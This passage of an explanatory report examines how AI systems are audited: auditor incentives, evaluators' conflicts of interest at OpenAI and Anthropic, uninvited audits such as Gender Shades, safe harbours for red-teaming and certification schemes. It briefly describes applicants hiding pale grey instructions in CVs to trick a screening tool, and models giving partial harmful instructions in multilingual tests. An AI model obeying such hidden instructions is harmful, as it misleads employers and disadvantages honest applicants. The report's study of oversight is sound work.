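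The hospital should therefore start with its two claims and work out what the auditor needs to test each one. To test "robust", the auditor needs the tool with its filter on and off, and a list of past attacks by applicants. To test "unbiased", the auditor needs real applicants' scores by group and, if a gap appears, the training data and an hour with the engineer who selected it. If the vendor refuses any of these requests, the auditor should ask for the reason in writing and tell the hospital which conclusion the audit can no longer reach.

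## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Suppose the vendor of the CV tool pays an auditor $50,000 a year. If the auditor reports that the tool marks down women, the vendor will probably hire somebody else next year, and the auditor will lose the $50,000. A false "all clear" costs the auditor nothing unless someone discovers it. If discovery would cost the auditor $500,000 in lawsuits and lost clients, an honest report is the better financial choice only when the chance of discovery is above 10%, since 10% of $500,000 is $50,000. The chance may be far lower if the vendor never publishes the audit.

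An auditor who is friendly with the company being audited can favor it without lying. The auditor might run one test fewer, or write "minor variation" where an auditor with no ties to the company would write "bias", and sincerely believe it.

### Routes of influence

The fee for the current audit is only one of the ways a company can influence its assessor.

| Route | How it could affect the audit of the CV tool |
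|---|---|
| Selection | The vendor interviews three auditors and picks the one that has never failed a client |
| Fee | The vendor pays too little for real testing, so the auditor relies on the vendor's own figures |
| Scope | The vendor orders a test with swapped names and leaves out career breaks |
| Future contracts | The auditor hopes for next year's audit, or for consulting work |
| Equity | The lead auditor owns shares in the vendor |
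| Jobs | The lead auditor would like to work for the vendor, or used to |
| Access | The vendor can lock the auditor out after a bad report |

The promise of other work can badly distort an audit, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) illustrates with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also notes that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so an assessor who recruits them may accidentally acquire a financial interest in those companies.

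The prospect of a takeover could influence an assessor more than any fee. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four embedded assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a strong financial reason not to displease it.

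### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. For most of them, a private firm visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a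 textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that such back-checks could happen.
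- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely, which brings their share of audits down from 29% to roughly 6%.

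Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. The researchers also found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under the two sets, so the new rules changed how the same firms behaved. Higher pay alone probably can't explain the improvement, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by 26,000 rupees per audit and its pay by only 21,000.

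Plants under the new rules also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an honest report posed the greatest risk to those plants.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that accuracy pay helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and back-checks would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. In the $50,000 example, random assignment removes most of what the auditor loses by being honest, and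 a 20% chance of a back-check is twice the 10% at which honesty starts to pay.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The incentive is the same wherever a company hires its own auditor, and New York's bias-audit law allows vendors to do so. But three differences matter when copying the remedy.

AI has fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat, where 42 firms audited the plants in the first year and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, and one of them, METR, also works inside Anthropic. A random draw might assign specialists in deception to a question about viruses. Hiring tools are simpler, and Gerchick and colleagues found 11 firms publishing bias audits in New York, so a city could assign those firms at random. The city would still need back-checks, because one of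 the 11 had invented its scores.

It is also harder to tell whether an AI auditor is right. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two competent AI auditors could honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, and a bonus for agreement might penalize the better one. Back-checks suit the parts of an assessment that another team can repeat. That team could, for example, rerun 200 of the 1,000 pairs of CVs or reread a random fifth of the records.

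The plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. New York's law sets no limit on bias, so more truthful audits there would inform applicants but wouldn't by themselves require an employer to change anything.

### How AI companies and evaluators handle money

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though it says some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most obvious kind of pressure, and paying assessors lets organisations without rich donors take part. But an assessor can still hope for another contract, and OpenAI decides who gets it. The Gujarat auditors' fee in the first year also didn't depend on what they reported, and the scheme went further by not letting plants choose their auditors. A sample contract that OpenAI published makes its terms confidential, so readers may be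 unable to find out what an assessor earned.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. The operational requirement is hard to apply to evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on its laptops. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. When METR uses tokens to test the donor's own model, the company is providing access that the assessment requires. Tokens that help METR write its own software are closer to a gift. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing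 the value of the tokens it uses for each purpose.

### Testing an arrangement against the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators' work on 18 September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such evaluators. Eight weeks later, the nonprofit research lab Transluce announced the terms of its pilot at OpenAI in enough detail to compare them with the letter's conditions.

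| What the letter asks for | What Transluce has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: editorial control, no ownership by the company, no other significant business with it, no reward that depends on the findings | Editorial control, with some restrictions, and no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace, and approves each member of the team | Mostly met |
| Several expert organisations, free to say where they disagree | OpenAI has four assessors, but gave them different tasks | Partly met |
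| Transparency about methods, findings, access and terms, with time-limited redactions for a few listed reasons, and a direct line to the board | Published terms, and an unredacted report to the board's safety committee. OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | OpenAI has no fee to withdraw, and Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee. The announced terms include no protection from lawsuits | Partly met |
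| Access equal to that of the company's highly privileged staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides | Not met |

OpenAI has good reason to check the team for security risks and conflicts of interest, so its power to approve the team may be less worrying than it sounds. But it could also use that power to exclude a known critic. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many of its nominees OpenAI rejected. It has already promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

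Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, had signed the letter in a personal capacity. Transluce has described the pilot's limits openly, so it would be unfair to call the pilot hypocritical. But the pilot shows that OpenAI has the stronger bargaining position. An assessor that insists on all five conditions may get no access, and OpenAI can then choose another.

The letter's signatories also have interests of their own, since many run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work, protection and funding if companies accepted the conditions. Those interests are no reason to reject the conditions, most of which would benefit readers too.

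### Shared funders, friends and beliefs

An auditor can refuse a company's money and still have personal ties. Curi reports that critics object to METR's ties to AI companies and to its staff's closeness to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about dangerous AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

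METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Nothing suggests that the marriage affected the findings. The dates would be more reassuring if OpenAI also said when it first approached Christiano.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case against METR and concludes that it is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The essay adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

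The argument about funders is less direct. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but says METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

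The friendships and the fear of losing access seem to me the stronger points, because they affect the people who write the reports. Their likely effect is also easier to predict. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would tend to make an assessor gentler, but a shared belief that AI could be catastrophic might make the same assessor harsher.

METR's record doesn't show whether these ties bias its assessments. It found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey, and NPR reports that METR's later assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research prompted calls for new regulation. But in three reviews of the company's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk was low. An honest assessor would have written the same if the risk really was low, so somebody without these ties would have to see the evidence and reach their own conclusion. As a more modest check, Gyges suggests that METR have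 an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Pooled funds.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with help at the start from the companies' own Frontier Model Forum. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. No single company could then punish an assessor by withholding a fee. But the companies could all want lenient assessors, and any of them could leave a voluntary fund. The fund would be much more stable if companies were legally required to contribute.

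**Public funding.** A government can pay assessors without asking the companies to contribute. METR already receives some public money, from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. Taxpayers bear the cost, and the assessor is exposed to budget cuts and to ministers who want their country's AI companies to succeed. A lack of money also held back enforcement of New York's bias-audit law.

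**Random assignment** stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but each new team has to learn how the company works. A new team might have missed the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system. Drawing a team from a qualified shortlist and keeping it for two or three years would limit this loss of familiarity. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, which is sensible but weak on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of its audits were false.

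**Cooling-off periods.** OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessors. Making assessors wait a year before they may join the company reduces their temptation to please a future employer. Unless someone pays them for that year, good candidates will avoid the job. A similar wait for people moving from a company to an evaluation organisation would keep them from judging their former colleagues, but an organisation of 35 people can hardly spare its best-informed recruit. That person could explain how the company's systems work and leave the conclusions to others.

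Having several auditors examine the same question can reduce the chance of missing a flaw. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing it, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. Teams with the same training, friends and funders will often miss the same things, so it is worth choosing teams with different backgrounds. With two teams, the company pays about twice as much, its staff answer the same questions twice, and more people see its secrets. OpenAI's four assessors mostly work on different questions, so they provide little protection against a flaw that one of them misses.

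For the leading AI companies, I would start by using a pooled fund to pay for back-checks, in which a second team redoes a random fifth of the auditor's work. This takes far less time than a full second audit and works even when there are few auditors to choose from.

Hospitals could do something similar for the CV tool. Thirty of them could pay $2,000 each into a $60,000 fund, choose an auditor together and later decide whether to rehire that auditor. They should do this before they buy the tool, because a hospital that has already used it on thousands of nurses has reason to want a favorable report.

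## Testing without the company's invitation

Academics, journalists, campaign groups and users can test an AI system on their own initiative, choose what to investigate, and publish what they find. Because the company did not hire them, they have no fee to lose. But they usually see only what any customer or applicant sees, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

A journalist investigating the CV tool could invent 200 pairs of nurses, identical except that one in each pair has had a career break, and send their CVs to hospitals that use the tool. The journalist would see the invitations to interview but not the scores, and so couldn't tell whether the tool or a recruiter had rejected an applicant. Rejected nurses could also compare their experiences on a forum, but people with a grievance are more likely to join in, so the forum would be a poor guide to how often the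 tool rejects nurses.

Uninvited testers have their own biases. Newspapers prefer a scandal to a clean result, and campaign groups have causes to promote, so the public probably hears about more failures than passes.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known uninvited AI audit, though its results are now dated because it tested products from 2017. It examined software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a photographed face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two existing sets of test photos, so the researchers built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as darker.

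This is how often each product got the sex wrong:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's software was right 87.9% of the time overall but mislabelled more than a third of the darker women. The set included about 270 darker women, so the standard error of the second figure is only about 3 percentage points, and chance can't explain the gap.

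Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap in error rates, because the European portraits were generally better than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%.

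Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm, a tie that readers should know about, though Microsoft's product hardly got off lightly.

### Did naming the companies make them fix it?

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Error rate for darker women, 2018 |
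|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since none would want to remain the worst performer.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The researchers compared only five companies and didn't choose them at random. Kairos had publicly engaged with the first audit, and Amazon was promoting its software to the police.

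It is also unclear whether publicity caused the fixes. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press covered them, and IBM already had better results when the study came out. IBM may have acted because it expected bad publicity, or because it hadn't known about the flaw before. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to report flaws privately to a random half of companies and publicly name the rest.

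Still, all three companies improved most for darker women, the group the audit had singled out. General technical progress would be less likely to produce that pattern, so the audit probably caused much of the improvement.

The retest also showed that IBM's reported error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women was misleading. IBM had used its own version of the test and counted only the faces about which its software was at least 99% confident. The repairs were also narrow, since software that is better at guessing someone's sex may still confuse one person with another, as the US government's 2019 tests of face recognition showed.

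### Uninvited tests since 2025

Singh and colleagues didn't need an invitation for their 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, in which they counted 27 private versions of a Meta model. Gerchick and colleagues didn't need one to study New York's bias audits either, because the law required employers to post them.

Testers also need less cooperation when a model is open-weight, since they can run it on their own computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by a network of government institutes. Singapore's institute tested two such models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

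The exercise used an AI grader, which disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. A difference of a few points between models in Japanese could therefore come from the grader.

### The case for protecting outsiders

Raji and colleagues argue in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy relies too much on audits that companies control. A company that sells software to the police will naturally check what the police care about, while people in the neighbourhoods they patrol may have different worries. Outsiders can also keep checking after the company says it has solved a problem. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook's job and housing adverts still discriminated after the company said they would not.

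This work can be legally risky. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its adverts, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it.

Raji and colleagues point out that auditors in fields such as finance and healthcare get access to confidential information, and want similar access for AI auditors. An oversight board would vet the auditors, who could be academics, journalists, law firms or public-interest groups. Professional standards would define when auditors are protected from legal action, and an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor could lose their credentials.

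The comparison has a weakness, because most auditors in those other fields have a law or a contract that gives them access. An outsider who needs a board's approval is no longer entirely uninvited, and the board could reject a troublesome critic. Requiring accreditation would make sense for access to a company's private data, but not for tests any customer could run.

Raji and colleagues also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would let users help decide what auditors examine. Evidence from nursing homes gives this idea some support, since complaints predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poorer areas complain less about some problems, so auditors who relied only on complaints would miss some of the people most in need of help.

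### A safe harbour for researchers

A safety tester often has to provoke the behaviour that a company's terms of service forbid, for example by getting a chatbot to write hate speech. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator plagiarised. (Southen is one of the paper's co-authors.)

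Testers also have some reason to fear legal action. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises:

- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed.
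- A technical safe harbour, in which the company tries not to suspend such researchers' accounts and restores any that it suspends by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer a transparent appeal.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

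Criminals could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud would have none. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for decisions about blocking accounts, because a company may have to decide at once whether to block somebody who is asking how to make a weapon. A researcher who is wrongly blocked can still lose weeks of work before winning an appeal. Advance approval avoids the delay but brings back a gatekeeper, which is easier to justify for research on weapons than for a test of whether a CV tool is biased.

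A company's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images, even for research.

Most of the evidence for the problem comes from conversations among researchers who already do this work. It shows that suspensions happen, but not how often, or how many people never started testing because they feared one.

### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a security hole in ordinary software usually tells the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Buolamwini and Gebru similarly gave the three companies early notice.

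It is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw in an AI model, because many companies may build products on the same model. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said the field had no standard procedure for reporting flaws. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented one, called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of their models, automated checks would help verify reports, and an adjudication process would settle disputes. People could report more kinds of flaws as they found new uses for the models.

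The adjudication matters because people may disagree about what counts as a flaw, which they rarely do with security holes. If a nurse reports that the CV tool marks down career breaks, the vendor might reply that the tool is working as designed.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that legal protections should explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and toxic output.

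### Which companies have adopted these protections?

None of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues reviewed offered comprehensive protection, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* also stresses. OpenAI came closest to responding when it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. The scope was still ambiguous and might not include journalists.

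In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim. HackerOne benefits from more testing, but the commitments would help researchers unconnected with it.

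CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no company that had adopted the standard at its launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's questions, but both had narrower arrangements. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy covers tests whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability, so it might not cover a study of political bias. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing with them.

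Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, where a buyer can look for it. The hospital could also add a contract clause barring the vendor from suing or blocking anyone who tests the tool in good faith. To keep fake CVs out of its real applications, the hospital could give testers a separate page that returns a score for each CV.

### Who gets to test, and where

These protections depend heavily on where the tester lives. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that doesn't protect a researcher in Nairobi from Kenyan prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues also wrote their template promises with US law in mind.

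Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three international tests. In each case they asked who decided what to test and how to score it, and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. Their framework does not cover legal protection.

Only two of the 12 projects were highly independent: one by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, run by South African universities. Both teams controlled the design and the resources. The African researchers behind another project, Uhura, designed their own tests but ran them on OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several Uhura co-authors worked for OpenAI. Either company could have ended the team's access, and none of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed renews automatically.

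Kenya's government institute gained more influence over time, but it didn't run the tests. In the first exercise with a documented Kenyan role, it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the next, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, which Singapore's institute ran and scored by its own rules. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but the published records give them no right to repeat the test. The AI graders tended to disagree with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were therefore well placed to spot the errors, but they had little control over the scoring.

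Money is only part of the explanation. Canada's institute has no record of running models in these exercises either, although it may have preferred other work. In a study of software that reads fetal ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. The cost of equipment was not the main obstacle, since the analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card.

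Adan and colleagues define independence partly as being able to run and repeat tests, so, as they acknowledge, its link with control over resources is unsurprising. They also relied on public documents, which may leave out some of what participants did. Their remedies are still sensible. They propose giving each participant direct access to the models, letting each lead part of the work, and setting written terms that last several years.

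If a hospital in Nairobi buys the CV tool from an American vendor, the Kenyan testers need their own account, permission to publish, and the right to rerun the bias test on version 4.3. Having a Kenyan co-author on the test is not enough without these.

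## Consultants and certificates

Besides facing uninvited critics, the vendor of the CV tool can hire a consultancy of its choice. Suppose one charges $90,000 for three months of advice on managing the tool's risks, an assessment of the tool, and a certificate to show to customers. The hospital then receives a brochure with the words "independently assessed and certified".

A vendor may ignore a consultant's advice, so a hospital that reads only the recommendations doesn't know which ones the vendor followed. An assessor checks the vendor's tool against a claim, but a certificate may cover only the company.

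### When a consultant assesses its own advice

In March, the consultancy advises the vendor to block hidden instructions by rejecting any CV that contains white lettering. In September, the same consultancy assesses whether applicants can trick the tool, and finds that instructions in pale grey lettering still work. To report that, the consultancy would have to tell a paying client that its own advice in March was inadequate.

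Accountants call this a self-review threat, and it can spoil an assessment even if everyone is honest. People who didn't think of pale grey lettering in March may well not think of it in September either, so they will test the white lettering, find that the filter blocks it, and report success.

Financial auditing has rules limiting what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a public company's auditor from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial software and running its internal audit. The auditor may sell other services, such as tax work, if the audit committee of the company's board approves them first. That committee, not the managers who prepared the accounts, also hires and pays the auditor. The European Union (EU) goes further for banks, insurers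 and listed companies by capping the auditor's fees for permitted extra work at 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years.

An auditor may still point out a weakness and recommend that the client fix it. The CV tool's assessor could write "the filter misses pale grey text", but another firm should design the new filter.

Few AI assessments come under rules that separate advisers from assessors, though New York's bias-audit law disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop the tool. Separation costs money, because two firms have to learn how the tool works. The adviser may also know the tool's weak points better than a new assessor would. The vendor can keep some of that knowledge by having the adviser give its notes to the assessor.

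A consultant who works for the hospital has less reason to please the vendor, but can still have a conflict of interest. A consultant who recommended the tool in January and reviews it in December is partly reviewing their own recommendation.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to control its work on AI. To be certified, the CV vendor would have to adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks of its tool and the effects on applicants, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and how staff can report concerns. The vendor may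 leave some out if it gives reasons, and it must record its choices in a "statement of applicability".

None of this sets a limit on bias. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that an organisation with excellent documentation can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, and that an audit of its management system won't catch this. For example, the vendor could set its own limit at a difference of 100 between the two counts of CV pairs, ten times the hospital's limit. It could write down its reasons, test every version against its own limit and pass the audit. An auditor might question the figure, but the standard contains no other figure to compare it with.

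The certificate is still worth something. The hospital's own test covers only version 4.2, and the hospital has to hope that the vendor will be as careful with version 4.3. A vendor that records every change and has somebody in charge of complaints is more likely to notice a new problem, and it can show the hospital the records.

### From application to certificate

ISO itself certifies nobody. Companies called certification bodies do so, following ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying management systems. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. A certification normally goes like this:

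1. The vendor proposes a scope, such as "development of CV-screening software at the Leeds office", and agrees it with a certification body.
2. The vendor runs its management system for long enough to produce records, audits itself, and has its managers review the results.
3. In stage 1 of the certification audit, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready.
4. In stage 2, they interview staff and inspect a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures.
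5. The auditors list any failures to meet the standard. The vendor has to correct the major ones before it can get the certificate, and needs an acceptable plan for the minor ones.
6. Somebody at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
7. The certificate usually lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a smaller check, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing it.

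Stage 2 depends on samples, so it can miss problems. Suppose the vendor received 60 complaints about bias and ignored six. If the auditors read five complaints at random, there is a 58% chance they will see none of the ignored ones.

To prevent self-review, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies to sell advice on management systems. Anyone who has advised the vendor must wait two years before auditing it. The consultancy with the $90,000 package therefore couldn't properly issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It could prepare the vendor for one, or issue a certificate of its own design, which might mean very little. The rules don't remove the other financial pressure, because the vendor still chooses and pays the certification body.

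A certificate issued in early 2025 could run until early 2028, even though the original audit predates ISO/IEC 42006. The hospital should ask whether the yearly checks since then have followed the newer standard, and whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier to issue this kind of certificate.

### A professional opinion on the tool itself

To learn how the tool behaves, the hospital could ask for an assurance report, in which an independent professional gives an opinion on a specific claim. Brown argues that the accounting profession already has suitable rules in ISAE 3000, its international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. Brown writes for BABL AI, which audits AI systems and trains auditors, so it would benefit if more companies bought such opinions.

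ISAE 3000 separates five roles, which is useful when one firm's name appears throughout a report. In the CV example, the vendor would be responsible for the tool, a technical firm could run the 1,000 pairs of CVs through it, and the hospital could both commission the report and be its intended user. The fifth role is the practitioner, who gives the opinion and has to be independent of the vendor. The practitioner may check the technical firm's measurements or take them directly, and the report should make clear which.

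The standard also has two levels of assurance, and a buyer in a hurry could easily confuse them:

- With reasonable assurance, the practitioner would write something like "in our opinion, the two counts differ by no more than 10".
- With limited assurance, the practitioner would write "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the two counts differ by more than 10".

The second sentence sounds reassuring, but it rests on less work.

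Either way, the practitioner needs suitable criteria to judge the claim against, which the bare word "unbiased" doesn't provide.

The EU's Digital Services Act has already tested this approach. It requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, including their algorithms for recommending and moderating content. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the Big Four accounting firms could handle the procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. Auditors struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for doing so and each firm had to develop its own.

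Brown concludes that the framework worked and only the criteria were missing. That seems generous, because judging the algorithms was the new part of the job, and success with the paperwork doesn't show that accountants' methods suit that task. Brown also concedes that nobody has settled how many outputs an auditor should sample when a system's answers vary from run to run, and that firms with the technical skills often lack assurance training, and vice versa. The hospital is in a better position than those auditors were, because it has already written down its measures and limits.

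### Certificates for products

Some certification schemes cover the AI product as well as the company. In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched one for AI agents, AIUC-1. Certification includes attacks on the agent itself, with new tests at least every quarter. This is closer to red teaming than anything ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

AIUC also insures AI agents. If a certified agent causes damage, AIUC may have to share the cost, so it has a reason to make the tests hard. But it can sell more insurance if more companies pass. Which incentive is stronger will depend partly on how quickly failures lead to claims. An agent that leaks customers' data may cost an insurer money within weeks, while a case about a biased hiring tool might take years to reach court.

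The nonprofit ForHumanity has more than 3,200 contributors, who write audit criteria, certification schemes and training programmes. Its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* (AAA stands for "AI, algorithmic and autonomous") is free to read and fits together with those schemes. The guidance gives organisations that buy AI systems criteria they can apply to a particular system, covering bias, testing, security and monitoring after the purchase. It also describes a channel through which anyone affected can report harm confidentially.

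The guidance, however, lets an organisation's ethics committee choose the fairness threshold that defines adverse impact, "e.g., 70%, 80%, 90%". A tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 would pass at a hospital with an 80% threshold but fail at one with a 90% threshold. This flexibility is sensible when jobs and laws differ, but a buyer has to know the threshold to interpret a pass.

| Certificate or scheme | What the auditor examines | Who wrote the criteria | Who earns money from it |
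|---|---|---|---|
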